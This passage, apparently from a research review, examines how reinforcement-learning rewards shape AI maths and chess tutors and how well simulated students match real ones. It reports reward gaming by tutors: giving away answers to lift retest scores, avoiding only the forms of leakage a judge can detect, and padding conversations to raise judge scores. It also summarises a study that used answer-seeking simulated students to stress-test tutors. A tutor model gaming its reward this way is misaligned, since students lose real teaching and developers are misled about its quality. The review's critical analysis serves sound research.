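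Training deals with noise by using many lessons. Each step uses 16 conversations on each of 16 problems, so a typical run of 100 steps involves 25,600 lessons and about 410,000 test answers, and takes 10 to 12 hours. One TutorRL run cost about $400 and covered a fifth of the training problems, or roughly 16,000 lessons. The largest EDUARDO tutor's average gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29 (confidence intervals 0.18–0.25 and 0.25–0.32), so training had a detectable effect on the score it was meant to raise.

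The gates probably give training a clearer signal than the test does. For a conversation with a gain of 0.25, failing a gate instead of passing lowers the reward by 0.45, almost three times the sampling error. A small improvement in teaching is much harder to detect among 16 conversations. That fits the ablation, where removing the gates changed the tutor's behavior far more than it changed the gain.

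Some of the measured gain does not come from the tutor. TutorRL's tutor and its untrained version both gave away the solution in most of their conversations in these tests, yet students still gained 0.13 and 0.14, respectively. Macina and colleagues infer that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts. In support of this, the student still gained 0.10 with their smallest untrained model, even though 70% of that model's messages were empty. A useful control would be a student paired with a completely silent tutor, since tutors should get credit only for improvement beyond that student's.

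Chance affects scores even more in small evaluations. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) trains a Socratic tutor, which teaches by asking questions, and subtracts half the leakage rate from its success score. The evaluation has only 30 items, so chance can move the success score by about 0.10 in a single run, and the paper treats smaller differences as only suggestive.

### Why two papers disagree about TutorRL's leakage

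In its own paper, TutorRL leaked in 5% to 25% of conversations whenever training included a penalty. In the EDUARDO paper, it leaked in 83%. The 83% figure may depend partly on which TutorRL setting the EDUARDO paper tested, but that can't explain most of the gap, because the same untrained Qwen2.5-7B model had leakage of 29% in the TutorRL paper and 93% in the EDUARDO paper. Both papers also used the same student model and took their test problems from the same subset of BigMath.

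The clearest change was in the definition of leakage. TutorRL's judge rejects a tutor that gives the full answer at the start, reveals all the key steps in a single message, or goes through the solution without involving the student. It allows the tutor to correct mistakes and clarify points in more detail. EDUARDO's judge also rejects a tutor that names the key method before the student has tried anything, even if the tutor does so in a question. For example, asking "what do you get when you factor out x?" counts as telling the student to factor out x.

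In the calculator conversation, the tutor said that the original number must be 9² and asked the student to calculate it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present this as good guidance, but EDUARDO's judge would probably reject it because it leaves the student only the arithmetic to do.

Other differences may have added to the gap. EDUARDO's conversations always start with the student's first thoughts, which may be just a request for help. If so, a tutor that replies by naming a method has already failed. EDUARDO's conversations can also last 22 turns, compared with TutorRL's 16, so the tutor has more chances to break a rule. The final judges were different models too. Running both judges on the same transcripts would show how much each difference matters.

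Until someone does that, leakage rates from the two papers can't be compared directly. Training also helped much less by the stricter judge's measure, reducing leakage only from 93% to 83%. This suggests that TutorRL learned mainly to avoid the forms of telling that its own judge recognized. That is still an improvement by that judge's standard, but a developer who wants students to choose the method themselves would have to include that goal in the reward.

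### Blocking answers before the student sees them

*Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also retests the student on the same problem with the conversation in view, but it stops most of the cheating earlier. A checker blocks any tutor message that contains the final answer. The student never sees the blocked message, so the answer in it can't raise the test score. The tutor gets a standard reply explaining what was wrong and can try again. Blocked messages earn no credit, even if the rest of the lesson goes well.

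This avoids balancing a reward for telling against a penalty for it. However, the checker allows partial solutions and intermediate calculations. On 3x + 5 = 20, a tutor could write "subtract 5 to get 3x = 15, then divide by 3" and leave the student to calculate 15 / 3. EDUARDO's gate would reject that message.

Sherpa also blocks help that doesn't suit the student. Its simulated students have different preferences, such as having the problem broken into smaller goals or seeing two approaches compared, and the tutor has to work out each student's preference from their replies. Students answered 36% of the test problems correctly without help, 49% with an untrained tutor, 53% with a tutor trained using TutorRL's method, and 69% with a tutor trained using Sherpa on varied students.

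Those students put the TutorRL tutor at a disadvantage, since it hadn't been trained with students who reject unsuitable explanations. A fairer comparison is between two tutors trained with Sherpa, one only with students who had no preferences and the other with a mixture of students. The mixture helped even when Xu and colleagues tested both tutors on a student with no preferences, whose accuracy was 63% with the first tutor and 76% with the second.

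### How the test favors some teaching methods

*AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) uses a simulated student's test results to choose training examples. At each point in a conversation, a model writes six possible replies, each using a different teaching method. The simulated student attempts the original problem ten times after each reply, and the reply that leads to the most correct answers becomes an example for the tutor to imitate.

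The student's accuracy on GSM8K started at 4%. It rose to 66% after up to five messages from a tutor that always used worked examples of similar problems, compared with 8% for a tutor that only gave hints and 7% for one that only asked the student to explain its reasoning. The trained tutor did best, at 73%, compared with 62% for TutorRL. The trained tutor chose worked examples for 80.5% of its first messages and 36% of its fifth, as it used more hints and corrections.

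Asking students to explain themselves was therefore almost useless by AdaTutor's measure, while EDUARDO's training more than doubled the tutor's use of a similar move. The systems use different students, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two tests, but the tests' designs plausibly explain the contrast. A worked example helps immediately with the problem in front of the student, and AdaTutor leaves it in view during the test. EDUARDO hides the example during the test but keeps the student's explanation. A developer's choice of test therefore partly determines how the tutor will teach.

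Picking the highest of six noisy scores also favors replies that got lucky. If all six replies gave the student a 50% chance of success and each was tested on ten attempts, the highest score would average about 70%. Ambati and colleagues discard ties for first place, which removes some arbitrary choices but doesn't correct this bias. They would need to retest the winning reply with fresh attempts to know how good it was.

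Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *UCO* that correct answers can't show whether a student understands or is only echoing the tutor. They reward each tutor message separately. Part of the reward depends on the probability the student model assigns to a correct reply, much as in the Reinforcement-Learned Teacher. But they calculate this probability with the tutor's message in the student model's context, so the tutor can also raise it by stating the answer.

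A separate part of the reward discourages excessive help. Wei and colleagues divide hints into five levels, from an open question to a full worked example, and find the level at which the student is most likely to reply correctly. The tutor gets the highest reward for giving help one level below it. For example, if step-by-step instructions work best, the tutor should only name the relevant concept. This gives the student some room to struggle, but it doesn't guarantee that the tutor will reduce its help as the lesson goes on. If worked examples nearly always bring the most correct replies, as they did for AdaTutor on GSM8K, the target will stay at step-by-step instructions.

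The choice of student can change the tutor even when the scoring rule stays the same. In *StudentSim* (2026), a tutor comments on a chess move, a simulated student chooses a revised move, and the reward depends on the quality of that move. Competitive players rated the tutor higher when its student had been a specially trained model than when it had been GPT-5.4. The players didn't know which tutor had written the guidance they were judging. Their ratings don't measure whether the guidance would improve a person's chess.

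### Rewarding the lesson without a test

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated student for the lesson but doesn't test the student afterwards. A judge model scores the whole conversation on eight qualities, including accuracy, leakage, clarity, adaptation to the student and emotional support. If the lesson is incomplete, all eight scores are set to zero. The reward is therefore a model's rating of the teaching rather than a measure of what the student learned.

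PEARL counts revealing the answer too early as leakage and penalizes it, but permits direct explanation when a student has tried several times and is still stuck. EDUARDO's rules mostly don't address this case. PEARL's approach comes closer to how a sensible teacher would handle the assistance dilemma, but it requires the judge to assess whether the student has struggled enough.

Scores vary more on some qualities than on others, and in a simple average the qualities with the most varied scores could dominate training. Chang and colleagues therefore round each score to one of five values and compare the conversations on each quality separately. They then average the results, so all eight qualities have similar influence.

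Before the researchers penalized length, reinforcement learning on this judge's score raised the score but also lengthened the average conversation from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds. More rounds give a tutor more chances to ask good questions and encourage reflection, whether or not the student needs them.

The length penalty is small. A score of 0.9 represents the range from 0.8 to 1, and the penalty can only remove the part above 0.8. If a conversation is ten turns longer than the shortest complete one in its group, a score of 0.9 falls to 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.88. Yet adding the penalty cut the average conversation from 15.0 rounds to 6.9. This is probably because training divides each difference in score by the spread within the group, so when the conversations otherwise have equal scores, even a tiny difference in length determines which ones the tutor learns from.

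In blind comparisons of whole conversations, teachers preferred PEARL to its untrained version 66% of the time, counting ties as half. They preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to PEARL. Their preferences are better evidence than a score from the judge used in training, but the students were simulated, and nobody measured whether they had learned.

Teachers also agreed with PEARL's judge on 82% of 300 pairs of conversations. Agreement was 94% when the conversations differed clearly in quality and 69% when they were close. The lower figure may be more relevant to training, where the judge compares several attempts by the same tutor at the same problem.

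Because simulated gains separate tutors so poorly, Macina and colleagues rest their claims about EDUARDO's teaching quality on outside benchmarks. One of their main measures is the reward model from MathTutorBench, a set of tests for AI tutors. This model scored the largest tutor's replies above those of human teachers 89% of the time, up from 82% before training. But when Chang and colleagues checked the same reward model against teachers' judgments in their comparison of 300 pairs, the two matched only 50.7% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Those pairs were whole conversations, while EDUARDO's evaluation used single replies, so the reward model may be more reliable there. A blind comparison of those replies by teachers would show whether they also prefer the tutor's.

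## Checks of simulated students against real ones

TutorRL, EDUARDO and Sherpa learned to teach by teaching language models. Whether they would also teach people better depends on how closely those models resemble real students. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded for their survey, 14 used or examined simulated students and 10 measured what people learned, but none did both.

A simulated student can make a tutor look better than it is in several ways:

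- It knows too much. The model can already solve problems that the student it plays could not, so a weak lesson seems to work.
- Its mistakes are staged. The model gets things wrong because its prompt tells it to, and there is no gap in understanding for the tutor to repair.
- It learns too readily. A hint that would leave a person confused is enough for the model to correct itself.
- It shares biases with the judge. If the same or a related model plays the student and grades the lesson, training rewards whatever that family of models happens to favor.

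Adak and colleagues distinguish checks of a simulated student's behavior and ability level from checks of how the student changes after different kinds of teaching. Checks of change matter most for an outcome reward, because the reward depends on that change. They are also the hardest to carry out, because real students have to receive the same teaching.

### Mistakes that no student made

A student who thinks that adding 20% undoes a 20% discount will say that a jacket reduced to 80 euros originally cost 96. If the tutor says "check your answer", this student will probably redo the sum and get 96 again. A language model playing the student might also say 96, but then give the correct answer, 100, as soon as the tutor expresses doubt, because it could solve the problem all along. The tutor would then get credit for correcting a misconception that the model didn't have.

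Yuan and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem the "competence paradox". As *StudentSim* summarizes their argument, a capable model's habits of reasoning well and being helpful override the instruction to know only part of the subject. *StudentSim* also summarizes a 2025 study by Martynova and colleagues, in which teachers found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat, too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from one message to the next.

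In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch between simulated and real students. They used nearly 2,000 online chats from the learning platform Eedi, in which trained tutors helped middle-school students with multiple-choice mathematics problems. For each student message in 382 test chats, a simulated student received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next message, which the researchers compared with the real one.

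Researchers measured how often the simulated student's message and the real student's message were the same kind of turn, such as an answer to a mathematical question, and how often both were right or both wrong. When the real student made a mistake, the researchers checked whether the simulated student made the same one. They also used a knowledge-tracing model to estimate how much each message changed the student's apparent mastery of the skills involved, and scored how similar the two changes were.

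| Simulated student | Same kind of turn | Both right or both wrong | Same mistake | Similarity of change in mastery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt | 50% | 59% | 2% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 with a personality profile | 53% | 60% | 3% | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 mini, told how its replies would be judged | 58% | 59% | 1% | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after imitating real students | 67% | 57% | 7% | 0.88 |
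| Llama 3.1 8B after further training with DPO | 68% | 58% | 5% | 0.88 |

The simple prompt was nearly the same as the one for TutorRL's simulated student, though TutorRL used Llama 3.1 8B instead of GPT-4.1. With that prompt, GPT-4.1 chose the same kind of turn as the real student only half the time and almost never made the same mistake. The personality profile barely helped, even though the researchers had based it on the whole real conversation, including the messages GPT-4.1 had to predict.

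Even a perfect simulation would not score 100%, because the same student could reply differently on another day. Scarlatos and colleagues found students especially hard to predict early in a conversation. Measuring how well an experienced tutor can predict a student's next message would give a realistic target. But some of the mismatch is avoidable, because a fairly small model improved a good deal after training on 1,147 real chats.

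The scores for change in mastery look high partly because of how the scale works. The researchers sorted the real changes into five equally common groups, from the largest fall to the largest rise, and scored each simulated change by how many groups it was from the real one. A simulated student that always landed in the middle group would be off by 1.2 groups on average, out of a possible 4, and would score about 0.70. The prompted students scored 0.81, which is not far above this very crude guess.

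Further training with DPO, using the average of seven measures of realism as the reward, raised most of the scores slightly but made the simulated student less likely to repeat the real student's mistake. The same thing happened with a smaller Llama model, whose rate of repeating the mistake fell from 8% to 6%. These are small changes in a rare event, but they are a reason not to judge a simulated student by one overall score, which can improve even when the model reproduces fewer of the mistakes a tutor has to deal with.

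GPT-4.1 supplied many of the labels for the real messages, and GPT-5 mini judged whether the simulated students' answers and mistakes matched the real ones. These judges may have favored students played by related models, but any such bias was too weak to put GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini ahead of the Llama models, which matched real mistakes more often. The researchers also report that their automated measures agreed strongly with people who had experience teaching mathematics.

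None of this settles whether TutorRL would teach people badly. A tutor might learn useful habits from a simulated student whose mistakes are unrealistic, as long as help changes those mistakes roughly as it would change a real student's. To find out how much realism matters, researchers could train the same tutor once with a prompted Llama student and once with a student trained on the Eedi chats, then compare how the two versions teach.

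### StudentSim's imitation of individuals

*StudentSim*, a paper mostly by researchers at Microsoft Research, trains a separate simulator for each person. It starts with a small model, Qwen3-4B, and trains it on pooled records from 100 or 200 people in a subject, so that the model learns common mistakes. It then continues training a separate copy on each person's records. This produced 60 simulators: 30 of chess players on the website Lichess, 15 of people learning English and 15 of mathematics students.

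Two kinds of test compare each simulator with later records from the same person. One measures behavioral fidelity, which is how well the simulator reproduces what the person did without help. In chess, this is how often it picks the player's actual move. In mathematics, it is how often it picks the student's own answer, right or wrong, from a list that usually has four options. In English writing, the score compares the rate and types of errors in the simulator's essay with those in the learner's.

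Guidance responsiveness is how often the simulator gives the correct response after reading the person's mistake and a tutor's comment on it. For comparison, the researchers prompted GPT-5.4 to play the same people.

| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
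| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

Much of the large difference in chess fidelity comes from the models' different inputs. StudentSim's input included five likely moves, with their probabilities, from Maia2, an existing model that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. The researchers left this list out of GPT-5.4's input so that its score would depend only on its own modeling of the player. Maia2's top prediction matches the player's move 45% of the time, so a model that copied it would score 45%, compared with StudentSim's 51%.

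The remaining six points are still an achievement. The chess test has 150,000 positions, so chance can hardly explain them, and Maia2 can't distinguish between two players with the same rating. In one position the researchers picked out, three players each made a different move. StudentSim predicted all three moves, while Maia2 predicted the same move for everyone. Pooling records also helped. For the three players tested, fidelity fell from 0.51 to 0.46 when the first stage of training repeated one player's records instead of using records from 100 players.

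In mathematics, a program that always chose the correct answer would have scored higher than StudentSim. The students answered 70.6% of the 990 test questions correctly, so this program would have a fidelity of 0.71 without using any information about them, compared with 0.64 for StudentSim and 0.61 for GPT-5.4.

That program would be useless as a simulated student, because it would never make a mistake. StudentSim may well predict some of the students' wrong answers, but a single match rate can't show how many. Separate rates for the questions that students got right and the ones they got wrong would be more informative. Without them, the mathematics result is weak evidence that StudentSim can predict where a particular student will go wrong, which is what a tutor would need from it.

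### A student that always learns from help

The fidelity scores at least compare the simulator with something a person did, but the responsiveness scores do not. For chess and mathematics, the researchers took a person's real mistake, had a language model write a tutor's comment on it, and recorded the correct answer as the response, although no player or student had read the comment. For English writing, the corrections came from real teachers, but the researchers recorded those corrections as the response instead of anything the learner wrote afterwards.

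The simulators therefore learned from records in which help always works. In one chess experiment, responsiveness rose from 0.17 when the training data included no examples of guidance to 0.83 when such examples made up only 2.5% of it. This increase can hardly reflect how individual players respond to teaching, because the records contain no such responses.

The researchers score against the correct answer because a simulator must respond to guidance to be useful for training a tutor. Maia2 can't read comments, so it would give every tutor the same reward. The researchers acknowledge that matching what a particular student does after guidance is a separate question, which would need controlled studies with real students. But their score can't distinguish a realistic simulated student from an unusually teachable one. If real students corrected their mistakes 60% of the time after the same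 comments, a faithful simulator would score 0.60, and StudentSim's 0.92 in mathematics would mean that it corrects mistakes too often.

A simulated student that learns too easily also makes it harder to tell good teaching from bad. Suppose a clear hint helps 70% of real students and a confusing one helps 30%. With about 11 students per hint, the difference would be twice its standard error. If a simulated student succeeds 95% of the time after the clear hint and 90% after the confusing one, reaching the same ratio takes about 220 attempts per hint. The clear hint still has the higher success rate, so training can work, but it needs many more lessons, and a small flaw in the simulation could reverse the order.

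When the tutor's comment diagnosed a chess mistake and named the best move, StudentSim played that move 99.6% of the time. This fell to 76% when the comment contained only leading questions, compared with 52% for GPT-5.4. One such comment, on an endgame, has five sets of questions about what the player's pawn move achieves and how the king could help instead. Perhaps three-quarters of players who had just blundered would find the engine's top move after reading such questions, but that seems optimistic for weaker players.

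These results would plausibly fall in the same order for people, since anyone who reads the best move can play it. But if the reward depends on the student's next move in the same position, naming that move will always be the safest way to teach, even with a more faithful simulator. TutorRL has the same weakness because it retests students on the problem just discussed.

One result in mathematics is also unexplained. On a sample of 315 questions, the same trained simulator had a responsiveness of 0.565 in one run and 0.952 in another. The researchers attribute the gap to tiny rounding differences, which can change an answer when two options are almost equally likely, and say the effect averages out on the full set of 879 questions. But the second run had about 122 more correct answers, and random rounding should make some answers right and others wrong. A change this large and one-sided suggests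 that the runs differed in some other way.

### The tutor trained with StudentSim

The researchers then used StudentSim to train a chess tutor. Each lesson started with a real player's bad move, and the chess engine Stockfish scored how much better the simulator's next move was after reading the tutor's comment. The researchers trained the tutor with GRPO, using that improvement as the reward, for 20 steps with four comments on each of 112 positions per step. That is almost 9,000 comments, more than real players could reasonably be asked to respond to in one experiment.

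A second tutor had the same training, except that GPT-5.4 played the student. A third had no reinforcement learning. Eight competitive players then rated the tutors' comments blind, giving each tutor 74 ratings in total.

| Tutor | Comments without a misleading factual error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalization (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
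| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor did best on every measure. In 67 of its 74 ratings, players found no misleading errors, compared with 56 for the tutor without reinforcement learning and 53 for the one trained with GPT-5.4. The lead of 11 over the tutor without reinforcement learning is unlikely to be chance if the ratings are independent, but they may not be, because several players rated some of the same comments. The difference of three between the other two tutors is too small to be good evidence that training with GPT-5.4 made the tutor less accurate.

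The reason the StudentSim tutor won is less clear, because its reward had two parts that the GPT-5.4 reward lacked. One scored whether a comment followed the intended teaching style. The other penalized comments that misdescribed the board, for example by naming the wrong square or a piece that wasn't there. The full reward multiplied these scores by the improvement in the simulator's move, so a comment that led to a much better move could still receive a low reward if it scored poorly on either part.

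The tutor's biggest gains were on the two ratings most closely related to these extra parts. It made far fewer factual errors after training that penalized errors about the board, and its personalization rating rose by more than a point after training that rewarded the intended style. Its rating for quality of guidance, which seems closest to what the simulated move was supposed to measure, was only 0.23 points higher than that of the tutor trained with GPT-5.4. The extra parts may therefore account for most of the advantage.

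The researchers treat the two extra scores as a benefit of StudentSim, because both are computed from the simulator's internal activity, which developers can't access in a closed model such as GPT-5.4. That is a fair practical point, but a developer could check a comment against the board in other ways. The researchers had already filtered comments with false claims about pieces out of the tutor's earlier training data. Adding such a filter to the GPT-5.4 reward, or removing the extra scores from the StudentSim reward, would show how much the simulated student itself contributed.

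Using one model as both the student and the source of the other scores also risks shared bias. If the simulator misreads a certain kind of position, it may choose the wrong move and also miss the tutor's errors in describing the board. The human ratings help guard against this because the players could see such errors themselves.

The experiment provides even less evidence about imitating individuals, because the tutor trained with the pooled simulator, not with the 30 versions specialized to individual chess players. The players, like PEARL's teachers, also only judged the teaching, and outcome rewards were supposed to improve on that kind of evidence.

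### Students who only want the answer

Simulated students usually answer the tutor's questions and go along with its plan, whereas many of the Turkish students who used GPT Base asked for the answer and copied it. A tutor trained only with such simulated students may never have had to refuse a student who keeps asking for the answer.

In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) tested tutors on students who tried to get the answer out of them. The tutors, which included TutorRL, had the solutions to 240 school mathematics problems and instructions not to reveal them. The researchers first prompted an ordinary language model to play a student and extract the answer, but it often solved the problem itself or started cooperating with the tutor.

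This simulated student, too, knows too much and is too well behaved. It would also have made the tutors look safer than they were, because a tutor can't leak an answer that the student has already worked out. Zhao and colleagues therefore used simulated conversations about 1,000 other problems to train a model to keep pressing for the answer. They propose this model as a standard test for tutors.

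Tutors often gave away the answer under pressure. The most effective of the six kinds of pressure tested got the answer in 74% of conversations, averaged across tutors. When it worked, it took about five turns. The least effective kind took almost ten, so a test that stopped after three or four exchanges would miss many of the failures. Tutors gave away the answer less often when they had to plan their teaching before each reply, or when other models checked their replies and rewrote those that revealed it.

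These results are best read as a stress test. The answer-seeking student learned from demands that the researchers and a language model wrote, not from records of real students, so the 74% figure does not estimate how often students in a class would get the answer. The test is also narrow because, like Sherpa's checker, it counts only the final answer as leakage.

A tutor trained only with such students might develop the opposite problem and learn to treat every request for help as an attempt to cheat, even one from a student who has tried four times and is stuck. Developers would need to train the tutor with both kinds of student and use a reward that, like PEARL's, lets it explain more to the one who has tried.

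### Testing a tutor on several simulated students

The idea of using more than one simulated student is older than language-model tutors. Earlier teaching software used statistical models of learning, such as Bayesian knowledge tracing, to decide which exercise to give next. Researchers could choose the sequence that worked best on a simulated learner and then report its results on that same learner, which made the sequence look good. In *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017), Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill proposed testing each teaching method on several student models, including ones that weren't used to design it.

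The results form a table with a row for each student model and a column for each way of teaching. Suppose a developer has trained tutor A on a cooperative simulated student and wants to know whether to replace an older tutor, B. The learning gains might look like this:

| Simulated student | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| The cooperative student used to train A | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A student that repeats a mistake until it has worked through an example | 0.10 | 0.18 |
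| A student that keeps asking for the answer | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The first row alone would favor replacing B with A. The other two rows suggest that A has learned to exploit something about its training partner, and that the developer should find out what before letting students use A. If A had done better in every row, the case for a trial with real students would be stronger, because A's advantage would not depend on one account of how students learn.

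Developers could now include rows for a model trained on the Eedi chats, the answer-seeking student and students with different preferences like those in Sherpa. *StudentSim* also allows some control over how a simulator responds to teaching. When the researchers gave leading questions four times their usual weight in training, the simulator found the best chess move after such questions 67% of the time, up from 61%. They suggest the same approach could produce a simulated student that tends to ignore leading questions.

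Agreement between student models is reassuring only if the models are wrong in different ways. Nearly all of these students are language models, which don't get bored and, like EDUARDO's unchanging student, don't forget. A tutor that exploits one of these shared traits could win in every row and still fail in a classroom. The comparison gives a good reason to hold back a tutor that loses in several rows, but a much weaker reason to trust one that wins in all of them.

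Researchers could test for shared flaws by simulating experiments whose results with people are already known. A simulated student could practice with GPT Base, with GPT Tutor or with no assistant, and then take an exam alone. The Turkish students who practiced with GPT Base did worse on the exam than those with no assistant. If the simulated student did equally well in those two conditions, developers would have a clear reason not to use it to judge tutors that might give answers away. Studies published before the model was trained would be a weaker test, because their results might be in its training data, but new classroom trials could provide results that aren't.

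## Experiments that use real students' test results

Trials in Taipei, the Netherlands and the UK have collected results from hundreds of students who learned with language models. The researchers used these results to evaluate a finished tutor or a system trained on some other measure, and none of them trained a tutor on the results themselves. Evidence of lasting learning is also rare. Only one of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded met their strict criterion for measuring transfer or delayed retention.

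### Choosing the next exercise

Researchers have been trying since the 1960s to use reinforcement learning to decide what a student should do next. This decision involves far fewer options than writing a tutor's reply. If software only chooses between showing a worked example and setting a problem, developers can search past students' records for the choice that tended to come before better scores. A language model can write so many different replies that past students will have seen almost none of them.

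*Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* describes a scheduler that learned to order activities for online learners without any existing data from the course. It compared favorably with two other ways of assigning activities when the researchers considered learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout together, but this doesn't establish that its learners gained more. All three measures matter because a scheduler could raise the average gain by setting much more work or by causing weaker learners to drop out.

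A recent trial in Taipei had a clearer measure of learning. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month Python course at ten high schools. Two of the researchers had also worked on the Turkish experiment with GPT Base. All students had the same lectures and a chatbot that gave hints but was instructed to withhold answers. A randomly chosen half did a fixed series of exercises that got harder within each module. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each exercise.

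At the end, the students took a written exam without digital devices. Those with adaptive exercises scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.28. The trial therefore gives reasonable evidence of a benefit but a very imprecise estimate of its size.

Chung and colleagues write that this gain equals, by some estimates, six to nine months of schooling. Those estimates assume that students gain 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year on broad skills tests. Students can improve much more easily on an exam about a single new subject, since a beginner can learn a lot of Python in five months. The comparison therefore makes the effect sound larger than it is.

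Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students with some Python experience gained only 0.01. The reported p-values imply that the gap between the groups is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The pattern is still plausible, because a fixed series of exercises probably suits an average student better than one who has never programmed.

### A reward for the right difficulty

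The Taipei algorithm couldn't learn from the exam, because students took it after they had finished all the exercises. Its reward came instead from a model of how students improve. The model tracks how many serious attempts a student needs to solve a problem. This number falls with practice, from a starting level toward a minimum. The algorithm estimates how much of that fall is still to come, as a share that starts at 1 and approaches 0. Each solved problem changes it as follows:

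new share = old share × exp(−speed × (1.2 + difficulty))

Speed is how fast the student learns, and it ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. Difficulty ranges from 0 for an easy problem to 3 for a very hard one. The formula assumes that students learn more from harder problems.

The researchers then set a target difficulty by hand. The next problem should be easy when the share is above 0.6, medium between 0.4 and 0.6, hard between 0.2 and 0.4, and very hard below 0.2. The algorithm gets a reward of 1 for matching the target and loses 0.25 for each level it is off.

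A slow learner with a speed of 0.2 would therefore get three easy problems, one medium, one hard and then only very hard ones. A fast learner with a speed of 0.5 would get one easy problem, one medium and then only very hard ones. In practice, the platform required everyone to do at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module.

The algorithm has to infer how quickly each student learns. It starts each module with a forecast based on the student's earlier work, including how well they used the chatbot. A language model then counts the student's serious attempts at each problem, ignoring changes such as corrected typos. If a student needs more attempts than expected, the algorithm gives more weight to the possibility that they learn slowly.

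This is reinforcement learning with real students' data, but it does not use an outcome reward, because the reward is calculated without test results. If the formula or the targets were wrong, the algorithm would earn full reward for following a bad schedule. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they had little pilot data and made many of these decisions by intuition, so they treat the trial as the main check on the design.

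The algorithm never trained on the exam, so it couldn't have learned to game it. The exam result is therefore more trustworthy evidence than the simulated test scores that TutorRL and EDUARDO trained on. However, the trial compared one complete schedule with another, so it can't show that these particular targets are the best ones. The researchers could test this by randomly shifting the targets for some students and comparing their exam scores.

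Students with adaptive exercises solved about the same number of problems as the others but spent more time and made more attempts. In the researchers' statistical analysis, either difference accounts for nearly all of the exam gain. But the researchers did not randomly assign students to spend more time, so some other difference between students could have caused both the extra time and the exam gain.

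The adaptive group also got harder problems on average. Chung and colleagues argue that this can't explain the gain, but their evidence comes from only 28 students in the pilot study. Among them, one extra level of difficulty was associated with exam scores 0.42 standard deviations higher (standard error 0.36), which is compatible with no benefit or a very large one.

The Taipei students had to solve each problem before they could continue, so more time usually meant more work on the problem. That does not make time spent a good reward for a tutor, because a chatbot rewarded for time could earn more by giving slow or confusing help.

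The team also randomly varied the chatbot's teaching style and found no significant differences in exam scores or engagement. The styles may have been too similar, since all of them kept replies short and withheld direct answers. Or their effects may have been too small to detect with several hundred students. In either case, the researchers could learn almost nothing from the exam scores about how to improve the chatbot's wording.

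### A tutor that adapted to real conversations

A Dutch tutoring company let its tutor's behavior change as real students used it, but a language model supplied the reward. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026), a different group from PEARL's, built a router that picks one of 20 sets of teaching instructions for each topic. For example, under one set the tutor acts as a warm, step-by-step coach, and under another it has the student explain the subject.

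After each conversation, GPT-5 mini checked for 14 features, such as signs of understanding or curiosity. The researchers combined these into a score, giving more weight to features that correlated with better learning outcomes in a set of human-labeled conversations. They trained the router briefly on simulated students, then updated it daily with real conversations in March and April 2026.

The test covered 656 conversations with 359 high-school students. The router's conversations had an average score of 0.565, compared with 0.569 for those with the company's usual instructions. Students went on to exercises after 19.1% of conversations when the router used its preferred instructions, and after 19.6% with the usual ones. The figure was 28.1% when the router varied its choices to gather more data, but it did this in only a fifth of its conversations, and the improvement wasn't statistically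 significant.

The researchers defend the score because it averaged 0.599 for conversations that led to exercises, compared with 0.560 for those that didn't. But the score depends heavily on the student. In simulation, conversations with motivated students averaged 0.733 and those with unmotivated students 0.544, a gap almost five times as large. Motivated students may get higher scores and be more willing to do exercises, whatever the tutor does.

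During the simulated training, the router came to favor having students explain the subject, but with real students it switched to the coaching instructions, which scored better. The best approach by the same judge's standard therefore differed for real students, which supports the worries about simulated ones.

The study provides very little evidence about learning, because about four in five conversations ended without any exercises. The researchers could compare exercise accuracy after higher-scoring and lower-scoring conversations in only 56 cases. Accuracy was 76% after the higher-scoring conversations and 70% after the lower-scoring ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A reward based on exercise results would have missed most conversations and given the most weight to students who like doing exercises.

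### The LearnLM trial in UK schools

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the learning platform Eedi, reports a seven-week trial of Google's tutoring model LearnLM with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. Nearly every lesson in the trial led to further questions.

Students worked through short mathematics units on Eedi. When they got the first question in a unit wrong, 91 of them received a written hint about their mistake. The other 74 chatted with a tutor, and the platform randomly assigned each session to either a human tutor alone or LearnLM with a human supervisor. The students then retried the question. If they were still wrong, they got a new question on the same topic before moving on.

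The table gives the success rates, adjusted for how well the students had done before the trial.

| Measure | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on a second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct on any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Correct on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

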